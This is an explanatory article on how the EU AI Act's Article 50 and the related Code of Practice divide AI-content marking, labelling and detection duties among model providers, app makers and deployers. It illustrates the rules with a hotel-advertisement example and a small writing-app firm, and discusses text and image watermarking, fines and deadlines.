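# Dividing AI transparency duties between model providers and downstream deployers

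## The AI supply chain and what each party in it can disclose

AI transparency duties are legal obligations to disclose that a picture, recording, text or conversation comes from an AI system, or to give others the facts they need to disclose it. Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has imposed several such duties since 2 August 2026. California, China, India and South Korea have their own rules. Few AI products come from a single company. One firm trains a model, another builds an app around it, a third uses the app in its business, and a website shows the result to the public. Lawmakers have to decide which party owes which disclosure. If they assign a duty badly, it can fall on a firm that does not know the relevant fact or cannot act on it.

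### One image and the parties behind it

Suppose a travel company wants a picture for an advertisement. The supply chain begins with a model provider, the company that trained an image model. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. The model provider keeps the weights on its own servers and rents out access through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send requests and get back results.

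A second company, the system provider, has built an image app on the rented model and sells the app under its own name. The travel company subscribes to the app, and an employee asks for a photograph of a real hotel with a sandy beach in front, although the hotel stands on rocks. The app forwards the request, receives an image file, resizes it and returns it to the employee. The travel company is the deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority. It decides to publish the picture and posts it on a social network (a platform), which compresses the file and shows it to a viewer who is choosing a holiday.

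AI supply chains often include more parties than a model provider and a deployer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) groups the stakeholders in these chains into infrastructure companies, model providers, data providers, intermediaries, consumer-facing companies and users.

The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers, though people often call everyone who builds on or uses somebody else's model a "downstream deployer". The app company is a provider because it puts a system on the market under its own name, even though it rents the model. The travel company is a deployer, even if it has no technical control over the app. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding reading of Article 50, the deployer is whoever decides to use the system, for what purpose and how. One company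 can hold both roles, for example by building an image generator in-house and publishing the images it produces.

The social network holds neither role as long as it only distributes what others made. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require them to. The article also does not bind the model provider at the start of the chain if it only supplies a model to others. Its duties therefore apply to the two companies between the model provider and the social network.

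### Five kinds of disclosure

The model provider gives the system provider documentation on what the model is and how it behaves, which the viewer never sees. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces how information about a hiring tool is passed on. The model provider gives the tool's developer a set of required facts, plus whatever their contract adds. The developer gives the human resources department instructions for use, and the department tells applicants what part the AI played in the decision. Facts can go missing at each handover. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines a developer that must explain its system's predictions but cannot probe the model it rents. The developer has to base its explanation on those from further up the chain, which can become less accurate with every link. OpenAI accepts requests from EU customers for model documentation, and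 its help page *EU AI Act* leaves customers responsible for working out and meeting their own obligations.

Marking means putting a machine-readable sign in or on the content. The viewer of the hotel picture would not notice it. Software would.

For marking to work, someone has to supply a tool that reads the mark and reports the result in a form people understand. In the European Commission's view, a provider that marks its output without making detection available has not complied. Today's tools are limited. OpenAI's checker reads only OpenAI's marks, so if it finds none, another company's model may still have made the picture. A viewer would need to know which checker to try, and even then a missing mark proves little.

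A label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" across the corner of the advertisement. Labelling requires a judgement about context, because the same picture might mislead in an advertisement but fool nobody in a satirical magazine. The app company does not know where its customer will publish, so Article 50 makes the deployer responsible for labelling and the system provider responsible for marking and detection.

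The system provider is also responsible for the AI-interaction notice, which informs people that they are dealing with an AI system. In the hotel example, the notice is for the employee who types requests into the app. The holidaymaker is not owed one because they only look at a picture and do not interact with the system. If the travel company added a booking chatbot to its website, the holidaymaker would be owed a notice there.

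### How marks get into content

There are three points at which a mark can enter, and whoever runs that step decides whether the mark is there at all.

| Step | Who controls it when an app rents the model | Marks that can enter here |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Model provider | A watermark that the weights reproduce in ordinary output |
| Generation | Model provider | Text watermarks; some image watermarks |
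| After generation | Anyone who handles the file | Signed metadata; image and audio watermarks; text watermarks only by rewriting the text |

Metadata, which is information stored with a file, is the simplest case. The usual format for marking is the Content Credential, part of an open standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software that creates the file writes a short statement, for instance that an AI system made the image, and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Other software can then check who signed the statement and whether anyone has tampered with it. Both the model provider and the app company can attach a credential.

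Metadata is also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can all remove it. In the hotel example, the app resizes the picture, so the mark may be gone before the customer receives the file unless the app company carries the credential over or issues a new one. Text copied from a chat window has no file around it, and the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, accepts that such text cannot carry metadata.

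A watermark sits inside the content. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses for images. One neural network, the encoder, changes a finished image in ways people cannot see, and a second network, the decoder, later looks for the change. The encoder needs no access to the model that made the image, so it works with any image generator. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. Through a partnership with Google, OpenAI now puts the same watermark on images from ChatGPT and its API. So an app company with access to an encoder can also mark the images it gets from a rented model.

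Text is different because of how a language model writes. It produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally an arbitrary random number determines the choice. With a watermark, that number is computed from a secret key and the previous few words. The sentence reads as it would have without the watermark, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the word choices fit it more closely than chance would explain.

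An older scheme, which Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, set out beside newer ones, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. At every step the key and the preceding tokens split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the software nudges the model towards green. The detector recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. Unmarked text should come out about half green, so the probability of finding at least $K$ green tokens among $N$ by luck is

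$$p = P(X \ge K), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(N,\ 0.5).$$

For 65 green tokens out of 100, $p$ is between one and two in a thousand. The same proportion in a 40-token passage (26 green) would occur by chance about four times in a hundred, which is weak evidence for telling anyone that a machine wrote their text, so short passages are hard to detect. Passages with only one right answer at each step are also hard to detect, because the key can't affect which token is chosen.

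A customer who receives only the finished text cannot add this kind of watermark, because the draws are over and the customer did not control them and usually does not have the probabilities. Unlike a photograph, which has room for millions of tiny changes after the fact, a text can only be changed by changing its wording. Older methods swapped in synonyms afterwards, but Fernandez and colleagues judge them ineffective because they hold little information and break easily. They instead test having another language model rewrite the text with the watermark switched on. This works well on books and encyclopedia articles but much less well on computer code, which has to stay correct. It also means paying for a second model and accepting different words, which a law firm or a newspaper may be unwilling to do.

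So for text the app company largely depends on what the model provider offers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a watermark that covers text from supported models wherever customers reach them, including through the API and other companies' clouds. On some older models the mark may fail when the customer changes the settings that govern the random draw. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI's API customers must opt in to watermarking. An app company that uses OpenAI's model and does nothing therefore ships unmarked text. Editing can also make a watermark harder to detect. Rijo reports that a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages, but 17% after a quarter of the words change. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*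 calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations, which seems right given those numbers.

Whoever holds the secret key controls detection, so an app company that uses its supplier's watermark also depends on the supplier's detector. Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to eligible bodies, such as regulators, media and researchers, and to some businesses that must check marks for their own compliance.

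Anthropic says that it applies its watermark "at the model level", but the method acts on the draw, a step in the software that runs the model, and not on the weights. A person running the same weights on their own computer could therefore remove the watermark by going back to ordinary random numbers. This matters a great deal once anyone can download the model, but hardly at all while the provider runs it. To make a mark travel with the weights, a developer has to train the model so that its normal output already contains the signal. Weights can pick up such signals. Fernandez and colleagues point to research in which watermarked text left detectable traces in models trained on it.

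### Three questions for every case

Knowing who can add what does not settle who should have to. Three questions help with that, and they often have different answers.

Each party knows different facts. The app company knows that its app produces AI images. Only the travel company knows that the hotel has no beach and that the picture will run as an advertisement. The platform knows none of this unless the image still carries a mark or somebody tells it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that knowledge of risks tends to stay with individual members of a supply chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. Some risks arise only when the members' parts are combined, so nobody knows of them in advance.

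One way to divide the duties is to give each disclosure to the party that can make it at the least cost. The idea comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm. For marking, this test favours giving the duty to the model provider. If a thousand apps rent one model, the provider can build one watermark instead of each app building its own, and most of the apps could not watermark text at all. For labelling, the test favours giving the duty to the travel company, which can add two words to an advertisement for almost nothing, while the model provider would have to find out how every customer uses every picture. No party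 can make all five disclosures at the least cost, so the test has to be applied to each one separately.

A law may not cover the party best placed to disclose, or authorities may be unable to enforce it against that party. The AI Act covers providers outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it, but its labelling duty exempts individuals acting for purely personal, non-professional reasons. Authorities can easily find the few large model providers, but app companies are numerous, and someone who posts pictures under a false name may be impossible to trace.

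*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends a similar test, which allocates responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. But relying too heavily on control can leave some harms unaddressed. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews in which David Widder and Dawn Nafus found that engineers took responsibility for the components under their direct control and could overlook harm elsewhere in the chain. A law that gave each company duties only for its own component would endorse that habit and leave nobody responsible for the gaps between components. Under the AI Act's marking rules, by contrast, the app company may use its supplier's watermark, but the European Commission still expects the app company to show that the result complies. This formally closes the gap, but it makes the app company answerable for a mark that, in the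 case of text, another company had to make.

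## How the EU AI Act divides transparency duties

Article 50 splits disclosure duties between system providers, which put AI systems on the market, and deployers, which use them. Paragraphs 1 and 2 apply to system providers, and paragraphs 3 and 4 apply to deployers. Both must follow paragraph 5, which governs how and when they inform people.

| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
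|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System provider | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The fact is obvious |
| 2 | System provider | Mark synthetic images, video, audio and text, and make them detectable | Standard editing help; changes that leave the input substantially the same |
| 3 | Deployer | Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits | None beyond law enforcement |
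| 4 | Deployer | Label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Text under human review and editorial responsibility; a lighter rule for art and satire |
| 5 | Both | Give the information clearly, in accessible form, by the first interaction or exposure | None |

All four duties also have exceptions for certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

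The Act mostly divides transparency duties according to who controls what. Before release, a system provider can decide how its chatbot opens a conversation and what its software writes into a file, but it usually can't control what happens afterward. If a shop installs cameras with software that guesses shoppers' moods, the shoppers don't type anything into the system, so the vendor can't notify them through it. The shop can put up a sign at the door, and Article 50(3) therefore makes the shop responsible. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the shop must tell people that the system is operating but need not explain why. The duty also applies if the shop runs the software later on recorded footage. A notice doesn't make an unlawful system lawful, and a different article of the Act prohibits emotion recognition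 in workplaces and schools.

Several duties can apply to one product. If a chatbot makes pictures, its provider may have to both tell users they are interacting with AI and mark the pictures in a machine-readable format. A business that uses the chatbot to make a deepfake must also label the deepfake, and the provider's mark doesn't count as that label.

The European Commission considers a notice not clear enough for paragraph 5 if it appears only in a manual, in the terms of use or under layers of menus. First exposure is also counted separately for each person, so if a broadcaster can foresee that viewers will join a programme halfway through, a label in the opening seconds is not enough, and the broadcaster should repeat it later where possible.

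This gives deployers some responsibility for what happens after they publish. The Commission expects deployers in long distribution chains to take proportionate steps, such as contracts with distributors, to keep the label visible where people first see the content. The travel company from the hotel example has to consider how the social network will display its advertisement.

### The tests for provider and deployer

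A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and then places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. A city council that builds a chatbot for its own website, for example, puts that chatbot into service. A bank that hires a software firm to build a chatbot and launches it under the bank's name is the provider, even if nobody at the bank wrote any code.

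The name test is easy to apply because an authority can start with the name on the product and doesn't need to find out who trained the model. But the named company may have little power to change how the product works.

Who counts as the deployer depends on who has authority over a system's use, so employees who follow their organisation's instructions are not separate deployers. The organisation also remains the deployer when freelancers work under its control.

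Outsourcing can move the deployer role to another company. In the Commission's view, a business that only commissions an advertisement, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. If the travel company had ordered its hotel picture this way, the agency would be responsible for any required label. But neither company may know both facts that make the picture misleading, because the agency may not know that the real hotel stands on rocks and the travel company may never ask whether the agency used AI.

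The exemption for purely personal use covers only the deployer's duties. Someone who puts a deepfake of their family on a Christmas card doesn't have to label the deepfake, but the provider of the app that made it still has to mark it. The exemption ends when, for example, someone regularly earns money from the activity.

The Act applies to deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see the content. The Commission considers posting a deepfake on the open internet enough to meet this condition, but makes an exception for content that arrives through channels the deployer could neither foresee nor control. Likewise, incidental or unauthorised use of a system's output in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the Act if it never offered the system there.

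A company's role is tied to a particular system, so one company can have several roles. OpenAI is the system provider of ChatGPT. If its marketing staff used ChatGPT to make a deepfake for an advertisement, OpenAI would also be the deployer and would have to both mark and label the result. When another company's app runs on a model rented from OpenAI, OpenAI is only the model provider.

### Why Article 50 leaves out model providers

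The Act's definition of "provider", on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. But paragraphs 1 and 2 of Article 50 apply to providers of AI *systems*, so a company that supplies only a model has no duty under them.

The European Commission's Guidelines place model providers outside the scope of Article 50 but encourage them to build in measures that help system providers comply. They encourage suppliers of free and open-source models, and of other components that are not themselves AI systems, to do the same. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the article authoritatively, but it would need a very strained reading of the text to find a marking duty for a company that supplies no AI system.

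It makes sense to make the app company, rather than the model provider, responsible for the AI-interaction notice. People interact with a model only through a product, and the model provider often can't tell whether a customer will build a helpline, which needs a notice, or a spam filter, which doesn't. The argument is weaker for marking, because text from a language model is synthetic in any product, and the app company largely depends on the model provider to watermark it.

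Elsewhere, the Act does put duties on suppliers, for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes tools for screening job applicants. Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* regulation (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply fully. The Omnibus also adds fines for breaking this rule. The high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. Article 50 has no similar clause for marking, so an app company that needs its supplier's watermark has to bargain for it.

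How much this omission matters depends on what else the model provider sells. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their own chatbots in the EU, so they already need marking for those products and can extend it to the models they rent to other companies at little extra cost. A company that only supplies models to others has no such reason to develop marking. The separate rules for general-purpose models may still require it to provide documentation to the authorities and to the companies that build on its model, but that documentation does not mark the model's output.

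A marking duty can arise indirectly in one case. Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must reduce that risk, and the Commission says this may include model-level marking "where appropriate". This wording leaves providers plenty of room to choose other measures.

### Who enforces the duties

Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules and will do most of the enforcement. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems used by the EU's own institutions, and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has sole authority over certain systems.

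The AI Office's authority mainly covers products where one company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Guidelines explain in a footnote that this authority extends to the provider's duties under paragraphs 1 and 2, but to the duties under paragraphs 3 and 4 only if the same company is also the deployer.

The Omnibus goes further than the footnote by giving the AI Office exclusive competence even when the model and the system come from different companies in the same undertaking, which in EU law is a single business that can consist of several companies. A group therefore can't move supervision of its chatbot to a national authority by putting the model and the chatbot in different subsidiaries. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of the very large platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on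 online services, regardless of who made the model. National authorities keep some cases that the model-and-system rule would otherwise give to the AI Office, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices and certain systems used by the police, border authorities, banks and courts.

The European Commission calls the AI Office's role "limited", which is a fairer description of the share of companies it covers than of the share of users. Most app makers use models from other companies, but ChatGPT and other popular chatbots come from the companies that trained their underlying models.

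In the hotel example, who supervises whom depends on the tool. If the travel company's employee makes the picture in ChatGPT, the AI Office checks OpenAI's marking and a national authority checks the travel company's label. If the employee uses an app that runs on a rented model, national authorities supervise both the app company and the travel company. If such an authority finds that the app's output has no usable mark because the model provider never offered one, it can order the app company to fix the problem, but neither it nor the AI Office can fine the model provider under Article 50.

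Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to look into the matter, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. Once the AI Office opens an investigation, it can demand documents, inspect business premises and order the company to provide access to its system. It must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that there was a breach. The company can offer commitments to fix the problem, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case.

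Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice get a simpler check on marking and labelling, since authorities will focus on whether they follow the Code. Those that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the Act. The European Commission suggests they compare their measures with the Code's and warns them to expect more requests for information.

### How large a fine can be

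The cap on a fine for breaching Article 50 depends on the company's size. For most companies it is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is *higher*. For small and medium-sized enterprises it is whichever is *lower*. The Omnibus extends this gentler rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but are not yet large. With turnover $T$ in millions of euros, the caps are

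$$\text{ordinary cap} = \max(15,\ 0.03\,T), \qquad \text{smaller-company cap} = \min(15,\ 0.03\,T).$$

| Company | Turnover (EUR) | 3% of turnover (EUR) | Highest possible fine (EUR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 4 million | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Small mid-cap | 100 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| Company too large for the gentler rule | 200 million | 6 million | 15 million |
| Very large company | 10 billion | 300 million | 300 million |

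Under the ordinary rule, the small firm could face a fine of almost four times its annual turnover. The two parts of the ordinary cap, EUR 15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal when turnover is EUR 500 million. Companies below that turnover that don't qualify for the more lenient rule risk the largest fines relative to their size. In the table, the company with a turnover of EUR 200 million risks a fine of 7.5% of turnover, while the very large company risks 3%.

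These amounts are maximums, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was negligent or intentional, and how well the company cooperated. Member states can also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. The maximum fine for EU institutions is EUR 750,000.

If a company defies the AI Office's orders, the Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of EUR 10 billion, the maximum is about EUR 1.4 million a day.

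The caps also affect how much pressure model suppliers face to add marking. A possible fine of EUR 120,000 gives a small app company a reason to look for a model that comes with marking. Its current supplier faces no fine under Article 50 and will mainly care about whether it loses enough customers.

### When the duties began

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), changed the timetable for marking. It gave providers of generative systems that were already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in paragraph 2. The European Parliament and Council wanted to give these providers time to adapt without disrupting the market.

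The extra four months covered only marking and detection. From 2 August, a chatbot that also made pictures had to tell users they were interacting with AI, even if its pictures could go unmarked until December. Deployers got no extension, so during those four months a business could have to label a deepfake that the AI system's provider did not yet have to mark.

The deadline depended on when the system was launched, so an app launched in September 2026 had to mark its output from the first day, even if it ran on a much older model. The rule was less clear for systems built for in-house use. The Omnibus refers only to systems "placed on the market", while the European Commission also gave the extra time to systems that a company had put into service.

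Nobody has to mark or label deepfakes made before 2 August 2026, though the Commission encourages deployers to label those they still hold or distribute. Whether the duties apply depends on the creation date for images, audio and video, and on the publication date for text on matters of public interest. A hotel picture that the travel company generated in July 2026 therefore needs no label under Article 50 if it appears in an advertisement in September, although consumer law may still prohibit the advertisement as misleading. An AI-written article on public health from July does need a label if it is published in September without human review.

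## An app built on another company's model

Suppose the firm behind the image app in the hotel example adds a writing tool. The firm has eight employees and rents both its image model and its language model from a large lab. It sells subscriptions to the app under its own name to travel companies. Under Article 50(2), the firm is the system provider, so it must mark the app's output and make the marks detectable, just as OpenAI must for ChatGPT.

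### Which output needs a mark

The writing tool's four buttons correct grammar, translate, summarise a document and draft a newsletter from notes. In the European Commission's reading, grammar correction and translation fall under the exceptions for standard editing and minor changes, while summaries and new text need a mark. A "rewrite" button would be harder to classify, because its treatment depends on how far it changes the style, structure and meaning of the customer's text. The image tool raises the same problem, since blurring a face or colouring a black-and-white photograph is exempt, but adding a beach to a photograph of a real hotel is not.

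The firm still has the duty even if it sells only to businesses. The Commission exempts some business applications, but only if their output is strictly technical, is meant for a limited group of professionals and stays inside the companies involved. A newsletter for holidaymakers meets none of these conditions.

The firm knows which button its customer pressed, but the lab receives only a prompt and would have to guess the purpose. Anthropic puts its watermark on all text from supported models and warns that proofread or translated text can carry the mark even when the original came from elsewhere. Article 50 doesn't forbid such extra marks, but a travel writer who used the app to fix some commas may later have to explain why a detector links the article to an AI model.

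### What the firm can do without the lab

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content sets out specific measures for meeting the marking duty. Signatories mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. They do the same for text inside a file, such as a PDF, a Word document or a web page. Text that a user copies out of the app needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) needs no mark. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says the drafters discussed this threshold with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

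| Measure in the Code | Can the firm do it alone? | What the lab can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata on images, audio, video and documents | Yes | Metadata on files that the lab's own software creates |
| Watermark in images, audio and video | Yes, if it has an encoder | A watermark already in the file |
| Watermark in text over 200 tokens | Only by having another model rewrite the text | A watermark added during generation |
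| Free detection tool | Only for marks it made itself | Access to the lab's detector |
| Interoperable watermark detection by 2 February 2027 | Only for its own watermark | A detector that other companies' tools can query |

For metadata, the firm needs its own signing certificate and a safe place for its private key, even if the lab also signs files. Anthropic, for example, attaches a Content Credential when Claude itself creates a file, but if the firm's software lays out Claude's text as a PDF, the firm has to sign the PDF. Signatories must also do their best to preserve existing metadata, so an app that resizes pictures should carry over the lab's credential or replace it with an accurate one. The firm also has to prohibit its customers from deliberately removing metadata marks, although the drafters accept that nobody can guarantee that customers will obey.

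The firm depends on the lab most for plain text, because the lab controls the random draws that carry a text watermark. All of the app's text passes through the firm's servers, so the firm could instead log each output and compare it with any passage that somebody later submits. Under the Code, logging is an optional extra and isn't enough alone, but the Commission's Guidelines list it among the techniques that a provider can use or combine, as long as the whole solution meets the Act's quality requirements. A firm that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that a good log satisfies the Act. It would still have to show that it can match edited text to its log and that the log works with other companies' detection tools, which would be difficult. The log would also contain customers' unpublished writing, and customers might object to that more than to a watermark.

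### Detection for a small firm

The detection tool must be free. If it is expensive to run, a signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit unusually many requests. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free access. The tool must show what kind of mark it found, where technically feasible, and let users download a signed copy of the result. It must normally delete the submitted content straight after the check. An eight-person firm would probably rather send people to the lab's checker. The European Commission allows this but makes the firm responsible for ensuring that the lab's tool complies and presents its results clearly.

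Signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts for now, since the results can mislead. The figures from Rijo for OpenAI's detector, which catches 80% of marked passages and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, show how. If $r$ is the share of submitted passages that really carry the mark, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{0.8\,r}{0.8\,r + 0.01\,(1-r)}.$$

About 99% of the alarms are correct when half of the passages carry the mark, but only about 45% are correct when one passage in a hundred does, so most of the people flagged in that case are flagged wrongly. A detector that looked only for text from one small app would almost always face a rate that low, because nearly everything the public submitted would come from somewhere else. A detector for a large lab's watermark has a better chance of being useful.

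A reader can't tell from the lab's watermark which app produced a text. Anthropic states that its watermark carries no identifying information and that nobody can trace it to a particular organisation. A match suggests that Claude processed the text, perhaps through this firm's app or a competitor's. That is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether AI was involved. An authority checking whether this app marks its output has to generate samples with the app and test them.

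By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can offer a standard way for other tools to query their detectors, put a publicly readable marker in the content that shows which detector to use, join a shared detector run by several signatories, or use another method that works comparably well. Any shared detector must be open to small companies, but joining won't help the firm much if the lab that holds the watermark key doesn't join.

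### Responsibility for someone else's watermark

The app company may use the lab's marks, but under the European Commission's Guidelines it still has to show that the marks comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) concludes that many companies building on third-party models will need their vendors' help to be technically able to comply.

That help includes test results and documentation. Signatories have to test their marking before launch and regularly afterwards, and the Code lets a firm use the lab's material for this. Relying on that material alone would be unwise, because the firm's own software can ruin a mark that worked in the lab's tests. An app might assemble a newsletter from ten short passages, or draft half of it with a cheaper model that has no watermark. The lab sees only the separate requests, but the firm sees the finished newsletter, so it makes sense for the law to hold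 the firm responsible for the final product.

The firm can test the detector from outside by generating a few hundred newsletters with its own app, making the edits that customers typically make, and counting how many the detector still recognises. This requires access to the detector. Anthropic offers access to businesses that have to check their own Claude output. OpenAI offers customers a Content Provenance API that checks content for OpenAI's marks, but it is giving researchers access to its text detector first. An app company that has switched on OpenAI's text watermark may therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how well it works.

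Changing suppliers could also cause problems. A signatory that retires a detection tool has to replace it with one that can still detect the old marks. If the firm moves to another lab, last year's newsletters will still carry the old lab's watermark, which the new lab's detector can't read. The firm would need access to the old lab's detector after it stops being a customer, and it should ask for this before signing the contract.

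### The documentation that labs must hand over

The AI Act gives the firm a right to some information. Article 53(1)(b) requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build those models into their systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to comply with their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the technical means for integrating it, and information about its training data.

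Marking isn't on that list. The firm can still argue that it must mark text and can't do so without knowing whether the model's text carries a watermark, which settings weaken it and who can use the detector. This seems a fair reading, since the general requirement would add little if the annex already covered everything. But the argument only entitles the firm to information, and a lab that doesn't watermark its model's text can accurately say so. Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so a lab that does use a watermark can keep the key secret.

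### What the large labs supply

An app company can now get most of what it needs for images from a large lab. OpenAI tells customers that its marks are easy to carry forward "without additional investment". This is true of a watermark inside the picture, which the app can leave alone unless its processing damages the mark, but less true of the metadata, which the app has to take care not to lose.

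Whether an app's text carries a watermark depends partly on the lab that supplies the model. OpenAI adds its text watermark, textGrain, to eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU, and API customers anywhere in the world can opt in (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Anthropic marks API text by default but lists incomplete support for four older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. An app company that stays on an old model because it is cheap, or because its prompts work well there, may have to upgrade to get the watermark. Google has built its SynthID watermarks into the systems that run Gemini, according to InfoQ (2026), and has published open-source software for watermarking text. That software helps firms that run a model themselves, because they control the random draws that select each token.

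OpenAI makes the watermark opt-in, so the choice lies with the company that knows what the text is for. A firm whose app only corrects grammar can leave the watermark off, but a firm that has never read the documentation will sell unmarked newsletters. Anthropic's default puts a mark on those newsletters, and also on a great deal of exempt text.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the Code's provider section, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. Many smaller companies have also signed, as have some organisations that few people would think of as AI providers, such as Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council.

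A lab's name on the list of signatories doesn't guarantee that its API marks text. The binding commitments cover the AI *systems* that a signatory puts on the market, such as its chatbot. A company can also sign voluntarily as a provider of models, and the commitments then apply to its models too. Anthropic says it signed in both roles. Before choosing a supplier, an app company should therefore ask whether the lab signed as a model provider.

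### When the supplier offers no text watermark

Suppose the lab has no text watermark to offer. Article 50(2) requires marking solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The firm might claim that this phrase excuses it from marking text.

The firm can draw on point 81 of the Guidelines, where the European Commission describes feasible solutions as ones that existing technology can deliver "within the specific technical architecture and operational environment concerned". The firm rents its model through an API, so it can't access the random draws the model uses to generate text. Under point 81, a provider also need not use a solution that isn't available on the market, and nobody sells a generation-time watermark for text from this lab's model. Having a second model rewrite everything would add costs, which the Act lets providers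 take into account.

The best argument against the firm is also in point 81, which defines technical feasibility objectively, regardless of an individual provider's resources and capabilities. App companies can already rent models with text watermarks from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is feasible for a writing app to mark its text. This firm chose a supplier that doesn't offer watermarks. If that choice excused it, any provider could avoid the duty by renting an unmarked model, and labs that had invested in watermarking might lose customers to labs that hadn't.

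The wording of Article 50(2) also counts against the firm. One sentence requires providers to ensure that output is marked and detectable, with no exception for feasibility. The words "technically feasible" come in the next sentence, which deals with how good the solution must be. So a firm may be excused if its watermark fades when people edit the text, but still be in breach if it has no watermark at all. The Commission does accept that some live content, for example in video games, can go unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible and people know that AI made it. But that exception is for content that disappears as people watch it, and customers store newsletters and send them to thousands of readers.

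The excuse therefore probably fails for an ordinary writing app. An argument based on cost is unlikely to succeed, because the Commission's examples of disproportionate cost are narrow, such as car navigation systems and internal engineering documents. The firm would have a much better case if no model with a watermark were suitable, perhaps because the app writes in a language that only one small lab's model handles well. Even then, an authority could reasonably expect the firm to sign the metadata of exported documents, test whether rewriting works and keep asking its supplier for a watermark.

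### How model-level marking became optional

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) proposed that signatories who supply models to other companies should mark the output at the model level, which could have made things easier for this firm. The final Code, published in June 2026, only encourages them to do so.

| Subject | First draft | Final Code |
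|---|---|---|
| Marking at the model level | Model providers "will" build it in before release | Model providers are "encouraged" to build it in |
| Detector for the model's output | Model providers "will" supply it before release | Model providers are "encouraged" to supply it |
| Marks from a supplier | Signatories use only solutions whose suppliers accept responsibility for them | Signatories may use suppliers' documents and tests but remain responsible |
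| Detection of AI content that has no mark | Model providers "will" develop it | Optional |

In the Code, "will" means that a signatory must do something, and "encouraged" means that it is optional. But the row on marks from a supplier may matter just as much to a small firm. Under the first draft, a lab that wanted to sell to signatories would have had to accept responsibility for its watermark and commit to showing that it complied. In the final version, the firm can use the lab's documents but must answer to the authority if they are wrong.

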